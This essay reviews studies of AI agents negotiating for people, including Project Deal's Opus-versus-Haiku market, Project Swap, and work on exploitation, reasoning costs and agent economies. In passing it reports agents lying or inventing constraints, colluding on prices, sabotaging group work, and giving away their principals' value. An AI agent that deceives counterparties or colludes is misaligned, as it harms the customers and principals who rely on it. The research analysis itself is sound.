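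The ranking doesn't follow general ability either. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but ranks below it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive model, is level with Gemini 3 Pro. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining with private information, suggests one possible reason. More capable models created more total value in that study, but how the value was split varied markedly with which company made the model. When models from different companies bargained, the typical style of a company's models could outweigh a difference in capability. How a model bargained with a copy of itself also poorly predicted how it did against another company's model, so the study advises firms to simulate the exact pairing before delegating.

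Training can also make a model bargain better than models with greater general capability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the economic results of its negotiations. The model then captured more than twice the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The much smaller model that Hua and colleagues trained had only matched several large ones. A party that checks only whether the other side uses a famous model could therefore badly underestimate it.

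### A bigger pie with a smaller slice

A stronger opponent can leave the other side better off, because it may find trades that a weak one would miss. Suppose two weak agents usually reach deals worth 60 in total and split them evenly, so each side gets 30. One principal then switches to a stronger agent, and the total rises to 80. If the stronger agent takes 60 per cent, the other side gets 32, slightly more than before. If it takes 65 per cent, the other side gets 28, which is less than before despite the larger total.

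With P for the pie and p for the upgraded side's share, and a prime marking the values after the switch, the other side gains only if

(1 − p′)P′ > (1 − p)P

In the example, the weaker agent breaks even when the stronger agent takes 62.5 per cent. PieArena's ranking covers the agents' shares but not the size of the pie, so it doesn't show whether the weaker agent in a given pairing gains or loses.

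Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, looked at both quantities in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty, or decided which shared projects to pay for. The researchers varied how capable the agents were, how many took part and how strongly their interests conflicted. They measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers.

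More capable models raised joint efficiency but also took more from weaker counterparts. Zhang and colleagues place the shift from fair to exploitative play within the capability range of current frontier models, and they conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement. When competition was high, extra capability no longer helped consistently.

Calling play exploitative requires a standard of fairness. For the first two games, a Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, also titled *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximizes the product of the two surpluses, s₁ × s₂. In the job offer example, the high salary with an early start scores 30 × 30 = 900. Adding the 15-point signing bonus lowers the product to 15 × 45 = 675, so a candidate's agent that obtained the bonus would take more than the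 fair amount. For the shared projects, the standard is Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party pays in proportion to what a project is worth to it. If a $200 project is worth $300 to one party and $100 to the other, they pay $150 and $50.

A share can exceed these benchmarks without the weaker side losing, since even the employer who pays the bonus does better than in the halfway deal. The test for a loss is to compare the weaker side's result with what it would have got against a weaker opponent, as in the inequality above.

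It is also unclear which situations protect weak agents. The thesis reports the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords, while in shared budgeting the agents' main difficulty was coordinating when money was short. The later conference version reports that differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. If the accords and the treaties are the same game, as seems likely, these findings conflict, and I would not assume treaties are safe for a weaker party until someone reconciles them.

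LMArena ratings are a rough measure of strength, since voters reward answers they like and never see the model bargain. An agent can also earn more than other models without being a good negotiator. *SidConArena* (2026) tests agents in an open-ended game where everyone can gain from trading. It found that stronger frontier models earned more but still misjudged what resources were worth and bargained passively.

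### What extra reasoning adds and costs

Many models can write out private reasoning before they answer, and users pay for the extra text. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve bargaining. But *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) reported large gains from switching reasoning on.

They had copies of each model play three games in English, German and Italian. One was the item-dividing game Deal or No Deal. After talking, the players submit their claims secretly, and both get nothing if the claims conflict. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of letters, and the two have to make their grids identical. In Air Balloon Survival, the players agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit. These are the English scores out of 100, first without reasoning and then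 with it:

| Model | Deal or No Deal | Clean Up | Air Balloon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 → 87.9 | 75.2 → 99.8 | 80.1 → 98.0 | 62.5 → 95.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.7 → 75.7 | 77.3 → 96.6 | 82.2 → 97.5 | 61.1 → 89.9 |
| Claude 4 | 90.1 → 94.4 | 81.9 → 85.5 | 26.2 → 83.8 | 66.1 → 87.9 |
| Qwen3 80B | 22.5 → 57.9 | 35.8 → 87.9 | 0 → 88.7 | 19.4 → 78.2 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 4.0 → 18.5 | 35.1 → 28.5 | 13.2 → 14.3 | 17.4 → 20.4 |
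| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5 → 24.3 | 28.1 → 4.1 | 40.9 → 2.3 | 37.5 → 10.2 |

Hakimov and colleagues report that GPT-5 improved by 31.4 per cent while its cost rose by nearly 400 per cent, to almost five times the original price. The 31.4 appears to be points on the 100-point scale rather than a percentage, because in English alone the score rose by 32.7 points, about half its starting value. The improvement probably isn't worth paying for when haggling over a second-hand chair, but the cost of the model hardly matters on a large contract.

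Some of the gain comes from following the rules more often, not from better bargaining. The score multiplies the percentage of games a model finished within the rules by the quality of those games, so a model that starts formatting its messages correctly will score higher even if it learns nothing about its partner. This seems to explain at least part of Qwen's jump from 0 to 88.7. Llama's score fell, but its reasoning version is a separately retrained model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

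The two studies also measure different things. Every score in *The Price of Thought* measures joint success, such as an efficient division, matching grids or a balanced result for both players, so none shows whether an agent that reasons would take more from one that doesn't. Going from no reasoning to some is also a bigger change than going from some to more. An agent may need some reasoning to compare packages at all but gain little from more, though neither study tests this directly.

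Hakimov and colleagues also found that the open-weight models consistently reasoned in English while negotiating in German or Italian. A principal who reads only Italian could therefore follow the messages but not check the reasoning behind them. The leading commercial models reasoned in the language of the conversation.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measures a stronger agent's advantage in dollars rather than in the shares and points that benchmarks use. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude models buy and sell their real belongings, and the company published the results the following April.

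Each participant had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack, the company's chat system, taking turns in random order. People couldn't step in or approve a deal, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

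Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants learned which one only after a survey. In that market, agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, out of more than 500 listed items, and people met to hand over the goods.

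Participants got their models at random, and many had Opus in one market and Haiku in another, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with a strong agent and a weak one.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
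| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets. The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so a difference of $2 or $3 is substantial. Someone who sold three things and bought three would come out about $15 ahead with Opus rather than Haiku. For the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

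Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of having Opus as a buyer, probably because the two averages cover different items. Even the better estimates have a similar weakness, because Anthropic randomly assigned the agents but not the deals. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of their price advantage came from searching rather than haggling.

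### Whether anyone noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants also ranked their results in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the market where they had Opus higher, and 11 ranked the one where they had Haiku higher. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents got worse deals and didn't seem to notice.

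That is plausible, since hardly anyone knows the right price for a used bike, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the price gap. With 28 people, even a true preference of 70 per cent for the Opus market would have produced a statistically significant result only about half the time, and the observed figure was 61 per cent. The fairness averages may also be misleading. If one end of the scale stands for the buyer and the other for the seller, a strong agent would push ratings towards one end when it sells and towards the other when it buys, so the average could stay at 4 even if people noticed every lopsided deal. People's rankings of whole markets also depend on which items they got, and getting the right snowboard may matter more than saving $3 on it.

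### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others told theirs to lowball. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more for their items, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found an advantage of about $1, which was not statistically significant. Buyers with aggressive agents paid $0.56 more, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

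Anthropic takes this to mean that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The price data support that. But the estimated effects on the chance of selling an item are similar, at 5.2 percentage points for aggressive instructions and 6.6 for Opus, and neither is statistically significant. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive agents may have differed in other ways, such as having fussier tastes or better things to sell. In Vaccaro and colleagues' prompt-writing contest, where every agent used the same model, the wording of the prompt clearly affected results.

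### Did the market gain, or only the people with Opus?

The buyer pays whatever the seller gains on the price, so these gains would have largely cancelled out if everyone in the office had switched from Haiku to Opus.

The two additional deals per person could create value, because a sale that both sides want normally does. People averaged between five and six deals per market, counting both purchases and sales, so two more is a large increase. But the comparison is between people in the same market. An Opus agent that answers a listing first may take a deal that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made, which would leave the total number of deals unchanged.

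The deal totals don't show that stronger agents enlarged the market. The four markets had 782 deals in total. The real one, in which every agent was Opus, had 186, and the other three averaged about 199. This comparison is rough because one of those three was also all Opus, and the number of deals doesn't measure the value they created. Selling a mug for $12 to a colleague who values it at $13 creates $11 of value if the owner values it at $2, but only $2 if the owner values it at $11.

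To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have had to measure what each item was worth to the people on both sides. The interviews collected asking prices and minimum prices, but a number given in a short chat is only a rough guide to someone's reservation price, and participants had no particular incentive to be accurate. *Project Deal* is therefore good evidence that a stronger agent gets better prices for its principal, but it provides very little evidence about total value. The controlled games in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* are more informative about total value because the researchers set the values themselves.

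The participants were also volunteers from the staff of Anthropic, which makes both models, and they were trading low-priced things with colleagues. One told his agent that it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. Anthropic points out that it did nothing to make the market especially competitive, and businesses might configure their agents to bargain much harder against weaker ones. Because both models come from one family, the gap may be a different size in a market with agents from several companies.

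Other research also supports the direction of the price effect. Anthropic compares the effect with a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, who are not the PieArena team. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that the study found stronger agents could systematically exploit weaker ones in consumer markets run by AI. Hakimov and colleagues cite the same study for worse outcomes than losing a few dollars on a bike, with agents overpaying or breaking their budgets.

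## Markets, groups and cooperation

So far a party's BATNA has mostly been a fixed number in its instructions. In a market, it depends on what other agents are offering. Suppose the house worth $225,000 to its seller and $235,000 to its buyer attracts a second buyer who would pay up to $232,000. The first buyer can no longer get the house for less than that, because the second would outbid them. The range of possible prices shrinks from $10,000 to $3,000, and the seller gains without bargaining any better. Agents in a market must also choose whom to talk to, and poor choices may explain part of the lower scores in AgenticPay's larger markets.

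With three or more parties, some can make a deal against the rest. In the game that Godazgar and colleagues ran, three players divide 12 points and any two can agree without the third. No division is safe, because some pair can always do better by cutting out the third player. If everyone gets 4, two players can take 6 each, and the excluded player can then offer one of them 7 and keep 5. A safe division would have to give every pair at least 12 points. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the players would need at least 18 points in total, but they have only 12. Game theorists call the set of safe divisions the core, and here it is empty. Arguments can't produce a stable deal in such a game, so something else, such as a rule or a habit, has to settle it.

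A deal can also benefit everyone who signs it while harming other people. Suppose two sellers face buyers who will buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. If the sellers compete until the price equals the cost, buyers take 80 units and gain $3,200. If the sellers agree to charge $60, they sell 40 units and earn $1,600 between them, but the buyers' gain falls by $2,400, to $800. A benchmark that scores only the two sellers would give this deal the highest possible score.

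### Six parties and one contract

In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues built an early test of group negotiation for language models, based on what they called Scoreable Games. In the basic game, six parties discuss a building project with five open issues, and each has private scores and a minimum it should accept. At least five parties must agree, including the one that proposes the project and another that holds a veto. A deal can therefore pass and leave the sixth party worse off than if the talks had failed. In some versions, the researchers told an agent to be greedy or to sabotage the talks.

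Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with more models and added measures of negotiation quality and of how fair the benchmark is to different models. They confirmed that the benchmark is complex, but found its comparisons between models ambiguous and questioned how objective it is.

In group games, a model that concedes easily helps six copies of itself reach agreement. It can therefore have a high success rate and still be a bad choice for any one of the six principals, because the success rate alone doesn't show how well the model serves each of them.

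Pollo and colleagues also criticised how the benchmark detects leaks of private information, and said the original researchers had not tested thoroughly enough which parts of the set-up mattered. Leaks are hard to count because an agent can reveal its priorities without quoting a score, for instance by conceding on four issues in a row and refusing to discuss the fifth. With five listeners, a leak also reaches more parties who can use it.

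### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a more controlled sequel to Project Deal that used books instead of bicycles and snowboards. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading tastes. Each then sent a Claude agent onto an open trading floor to pitch the book, haggle and make deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

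Swapping can be hard even when everyone could get what they want. Suppose Ana wants Ben's book, Ben wants Carla's and Carla wants Ana's. No two of them can make a swap that suits both, so either all three must trade at once or someone must take a book they don't want in order to pass it on. An agent that accepts only swaps that immediately benefit it will miss this three-way trade.

To measure how well the agents knew their principals, Anthropic had participants rank ten books and compared each ranking with the one their agent produced. After a five-minute chat, the agents put 61 per cent of the pairs of books in the right order, or about 27 of 45, when guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which may be fair, but it is a weak basis for trading. If the errors were spread evenly, about two in five of the swaps that an agent thought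 were improvements would leave its principal with a book they liked less. The errors are probably concentrated among books that people like about equally, where a mistake matters little, but the share of pairs ordered correctly doesn't show whether they are.

A market like this can lose value because the agents misjudge what people like or because they miss good swaps. One way to separate these losses is to compare three totals, all measured by people's real preferences: the best possible allocation of the books, the allocation that looks best given what the agents believe, and the one they actually reach. In a made-up example where the totals are 100, 70 and 65, wrong beliefs account for 30 of the 35 lost points and missed swaps for 5. Anthropic reports that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about the participants.

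This result is nearly the reverse of the one from the car sale that Cosentino and colleagues studied, where agents knew their own side's exact preferences and still traded badly. Both results can be right, since swapping one book for another takes far less calculation than negotiating a contract with ten terms. But benchmarks that put the principal's preferences in the prompt leave out errors in learning those preferences, which seem to have been the largest source of loss in Project Swap. For simple goods, a longer interview about people's preferences might help them more than a better negotiator would.

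People also differ in how well they brief an agent. *Agentic Interactions*, a study from the University of Chicago's business school, calls this skill "machine fluency" and found that it varies a good deal and that people's individual characteristics predict it. Who wrote an agent's instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. The agents didn't know their principals' gender or personality, but both helped explain how well the agents did.

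Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, agents told to be as tough as possible did slightly better than others, while more cooperative ones sometimes knowingly took a worse swap so that everyone would get a book.

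Anthropic set the instructions in the re-runs, which avoids a weakness of Project Deal, where participants chose their own. The re-runs also average out the luck of individual conversations, but they reuse the same employees and books, so they provide little evidence of how strangers' agents would behave.

The cooperative agents, unlike the tougher ones, raise the question of whether an agent should be generous on its principal's behalf. An agent that gives up a better book so that a stranger gets one may be doing what its principal would want among colleagues, or it may be giving away something that isn't its own. Only the principal can say which, and the agent is unlikely to learn this from a conversation about favourite novels.

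### Keeping a promise

Project Deal's buyers and sellers worked in the same office, so people brought the goods as agreed. Elsewhere, an agent may negotiate a good agreement that one side then breaks. Whether a side benefits from keeping its promise depends on what happens afterwards.

Let R be what a party earns per round when both sides keep their word, T what it earns by breaking its word once while the other side keeps theirs, and P what each earns per round after trust is gone. If the other side never cooperates again after a breach, keeping the promise is worth R/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Here δ is the value of a payoff one round later, as in Rubinstein's game. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

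δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A supplier that earns $30 a month from honest deliveries, $50 from one shoddy delivery and $10 a month afterwards will stay honest if δ, the weight it gives next month's earnings relative to this month's, is at least (50 − 30)/(50 − 10), or one half. δ is also lower when the two sides are less likely to meet again. An agent that exists for one purchase has almost no future earnings to lose, so the penalty for a broken promise has to fall on its principal.

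In 2025 Elif Akata and colleagues published experiments in which language models played ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 scored well but was unforgiving. If its partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. Forgiveness matters because honest partners sometimes misread a contract or deliver late. If accidents spoil 2 per cent of rounds, cooperation with a player that never forgives has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 rounds. GPT-4 is an old model, and the experiments didn't measure whether better bargainers made more reliable partners.

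Promises are harder to keep when many parties share a resource. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with five agents fishing from a lake that holds 100 tons. The fish left each month double by the next, up to 100 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If one takes 20 while the others take 10, the stock falls to 40 tons and recovers only to 80, which lowers the sustainable catch from 10 tons each to 8. The cheat gains 10 tons, but all five agents share the loss. Averaged over the fishery and two similar scenarios, a shared pasture and a pollution problem, even the best of the models they tested kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when asked to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. This experiment didn't measure bargaining skill either, and it predates the current models by two years.

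Firms can avoid relying on an agent's character. *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, describes how agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY haggled over the price of US Treasury securities. Microsoft's treasury department gave its agent a description of an acceptable trade. BNY's software limited which agents could take part and what they could do, and had both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way. People then approved the deal, so the commitment came from two companies that have reputations and can sue each other. This was a single trade, which the companies billed as the first of its kind, and it doesn't show whether either agent got a good price.

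### Claims that others can check

PieArena's agents could lie without consequences because every negotiation started afresh. A shared record of past behaviour could remedy this, but only if it is accurate.

Cognizant's *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026) describes a simulated Halloween village that shows how a record can go wrong. All 16 residents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Eight house owners started with 14 candies each and eight monsters with one each. Each resident used one unit of energy per step, and a candy restored six. A monster's candy therefore lasted 6 steps and an owner's supply lasted 84, while an equal division of all 120 candies would have lasted everyone 45 steps. Residents could trade, share, talk and leave public signs that anyone could read or rewrite.

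One house owner, Reverend Silas Crane, kept a public log of visitors. He described a mummy called Amenhotep as suspicious and likely to use flattery, and later called him a "confirmed deceiver". When Amenhotep dropped his grand manner and spoke plainly, Silas took this as more evidence of manipulation. Other claims also gained acceptance because neighbours repeated them, although nothing in the village had confirmed them.

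Cognizant gave the residents clashing personalities and meant the village partly as entertainment, so it shows that such a thing can happen, but not how often. Cognizant didn't measure bargaining skill. Still, a supplier with a bad review could have a problem similar to the mummy's. If agents refuse to deal with anyone on a public list, a rival's agent can do a lot of damage by adding a name.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose verifiable credentials as part of the infrastructure for trust. They also suggest that an agent selling information could use a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, to prove how much information it has traded. A ledger like this would stop Silas's neighbours from rewriting his log, but it would not ensure that the original entries were true. Checking a seller's claim to have a rival bid of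 $232,000 would take other evidence, such as a signed message from the rival, who may prefer to keep the bid private.

### Splits that become customs

Parties can agree on a division even when many are possible and none is stable, provided they all expect the same one. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes a study he and his colleagues published in *Science Advances*. Populations of language-model agents played a naming game in which each agent earned a reward for choosing the same name as its partner. The populations settled on shared names without anyone coordinating them. A population could also develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent showed that preference when tested alone.

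Nobody loses when a custom forms in the naming game, because it doesn't matter which name the agents settle on, but in bargaining somebody may lose. If agents come to expect that sellers get 60 per cent of the surplus, a buyer's agent that asks for half will look unreasonable and lose deals. Baronchelli argues that agents will converge in this way on going prices and on what counts as a serious offer. The prevailing terms would then be ones that nobody authorised, even though each principal authorised a bargain. The naming game didn't involve conflicting interests or measure bargaining skill, but an experiment that did both would be easy to design.

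In the ultimatum game, people most often offer an even split, but most of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested made quite different offers. A group of copies of the same model could settle on a custom that people find unfair and keep to it without conflict, so a lack of complaints from agents is poor evidence that a market is fair.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

The formula for keeping promises also applies to cartels. In the earlier example, each of the two sellers earns $800 a round at a price of $60. A seller that undercuts slightly can earn nearly $1,600 once, then nothing after the price war starts. It will hold the high price if δ is at least 800/1,600, again one half. Valuing a long relationship and punishing betrayal make an agent a good partner for a supplier, but the same traits could also help it keep prices high alongside a competitor, at customers' expense.

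Baronchelli cites an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs consistently came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models. The sellers in their main experiment ran on GPT-4 and set prices repeatedly, each seeing what had happened before. Small, harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions changed how far prices rose. A firm could therefore end up with something close to a price agreement because of a phrase its legal department had not checked.

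Collusion has since turned up in newer models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports it, along with coordination failures and sabotage, in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Knudsen's Norwegian press article *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (2026) picked out price-fixing and sabotage as the main results. According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a defined request and getting a defined reply. They have trouble when they must deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy, which is always the case when two agents negotiate.

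Markets can fail in other ways, and more capable models don't reliably avoid these failures. Swarms, which makes software for running groups of agents, has published a re-creation of a benchmark called Agent Bazaar. In one of its two environments, firms compete for uncertain demand, and each sees only a small sample of the market. According to Swarms, the original paper's central finding is that market failures are unrelated to general reasoning ability. The benchmark can rank models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, but the order doesn't follow their general capability.

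Even this evidence leaves the question open, because general reasoning isn't the same as bargaining skill. A proper test would take models whose bargaining strength is already known from cross-play, have them set prices against each other, and measure how well the customers do as well as the sellers. There is reason to expect a weak correlation, because taking a large share from a counterpart, keeping a promise to one and refusing to conspire with one are different things. A single habit, such as making concessions readily, could help with one of these and hurt another.

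### Auctions and a currency for agents

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by their permeability, meaning how much they and the human economy affect each other. They expect a vast and highly permeable one to emerge unless people act deliberately.

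In one of their examples, two assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date. The first gives way, and the second pays it in a virtual currency that the first can spend on a request that matters more to its user. This is the same trade as in the job offer example, but spread over time and several counterparties. Suppose the first user values the room at 30 points more than the next best option, and the second user values it at 50 points more. A payment of 40 points leaves each user 10 points better off than if the first had kept the room.

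However, the first assistant has a reason to claim that the room is worth 49. An assistant whose user doesn't want the room could even ask for it just to be paid for giving it up.

The researchers also propose auctions, which can remove some of that incentive. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, an agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best to bid what the room is worth to its user. If the first assistant honestly bids 30 and the second 50, the second gets the room for 30. This design breaks down if bidders collude. If the first assistant agrees to bid nothing in return for 15 points from the second, the second pays the seller nothing, each assistant ends up 15 points better off than with honest bids, and the seller loses 30.

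Marginal Revolution's *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025) explains that giving all agents equal starting budgets could help to balance power between them. Bids would then depend more on how much users want something and less on how rich they are. But some agents would still be better at spending their budgets. Everyone in Project Deal had the same $100, and people with the stronger model still got better prices. Tomašev and colleagues worry that differences in capability, computing power and data could also give some agents an advantage. They think this advantage could exceed any that people have in existing markets because agents can negotiate so much more often.

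The currency has a similar weakness. It protects the human economy from a crash among agents only if people can't freely exchange it for dollars, but the researchers concede that a completely sealed market would be useless. Any exchange lets wealth back in, so they want regulators to control the exchange, though they note that no single actor decides how permeable the whole system is.

Speed adds another problem. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", like automated share trading, and point to the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Simple rules can also drive prices to extremes without any malice. If one seller always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25 per cent more than the first, prices rise more than eightfold in ten rounds. Baronchelli describes two booksellers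 on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology text cost over $23 million. Buyers can refuse such a price, but an agent with authority to pay might accept a less extreme one. People can't supervise thousands of deals a second, so they have to set limits beforehand.

For larger goals, the same paper proposes "mission economies", in which markets steer many agents towards a shared aim, such as solving a scientific problem. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an experimental system along these lines, in which agents bid virtual money for the next stage of a task and earn more if their work helps to complete it. It reports that division of labour emerges without a central controller. Those agents all work on one task, whereas a market for rival principals must also handle agents whose users want each other to fail.

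Baronchelli raises a different objection, about who makes the rules. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would rather have different institutions hold different powers. As a practical test, he proposes asking whether someone harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. An auction could fail this test even if it passed every technical check.

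### An agent that behaves like a lawyer

Another approach is to regulate how each agent treats its counterpart. In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the plans, reported that Anthropic was talking to law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests and still deal fairly. According to The Insider, which relayed the story, the company wants to know how assertive agents should be, when they should ask the user for confirmation and how far they should trust other agents. The agents' uses include haggling over prices, getting refunds and discussing employment contracts. Anthropic declined to comment. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), published on the French site Clubic, describes the aim as defending a client without crushing the other side.

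Lawyers are a sensible example to follow because their profession already separates hard bargaining from dishonesty. A lawyer can refuse to reveal a client's limit but generally can't invent a rival bid. A similar rule for agents, allowing them to withhold information but not to state falsehoods, would have caught most of what PieArena's judge counted as lies. It would not settle how much an honest agent may take, since an Opus seller that gets $65 for a broken bike may not have said anything false.

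One proposal is for the user to sign a document that sets out the agent's powers and limits. This would help with commitment, since the other side could check that the agent has authority to agree. But if the document states the highest price the user will pay, any seller who reads it will ask for that price. The document would have to prove that the agent can sign this kind of contract without revealing the price, which could perhaps be left with software that blocks any acceptance above it.

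Restraint can also be a disadvantage if only one side practises it. Suppose Anthropic's agents stop inventing constraints and a competitor's don't. If the association Zhu and colleagues found between lying and larger shares is causal, Claude's users would get slightly worse terms in each deal, and some would switch. A rule that binds every agent in the market would avoid this, as would a reputation for honesty that other agents can verify and reward. Anthropic is also in an awkward position because Claude may represent both the buyer and the seller, whereas a law firm would normally have to decline one of them.

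The strongest argument for letting agents bargain hard is that it could help people who now can't bargain at all. According to The Insider, Michelle Vaccaro told the Financial Times that advanced agents could give professional negotiating skill to people who could never afford a specialist. She added that the opposite could happen if mainly wealthy users get the most powerful models. A rule against exploiting the other side would protect a tenant with a cheap agent from a landlord with an expensive one. But if the rule ignored which side is stronger, it could also stop the tenant's agent from pressing a landlord who has always had the better lawyer.
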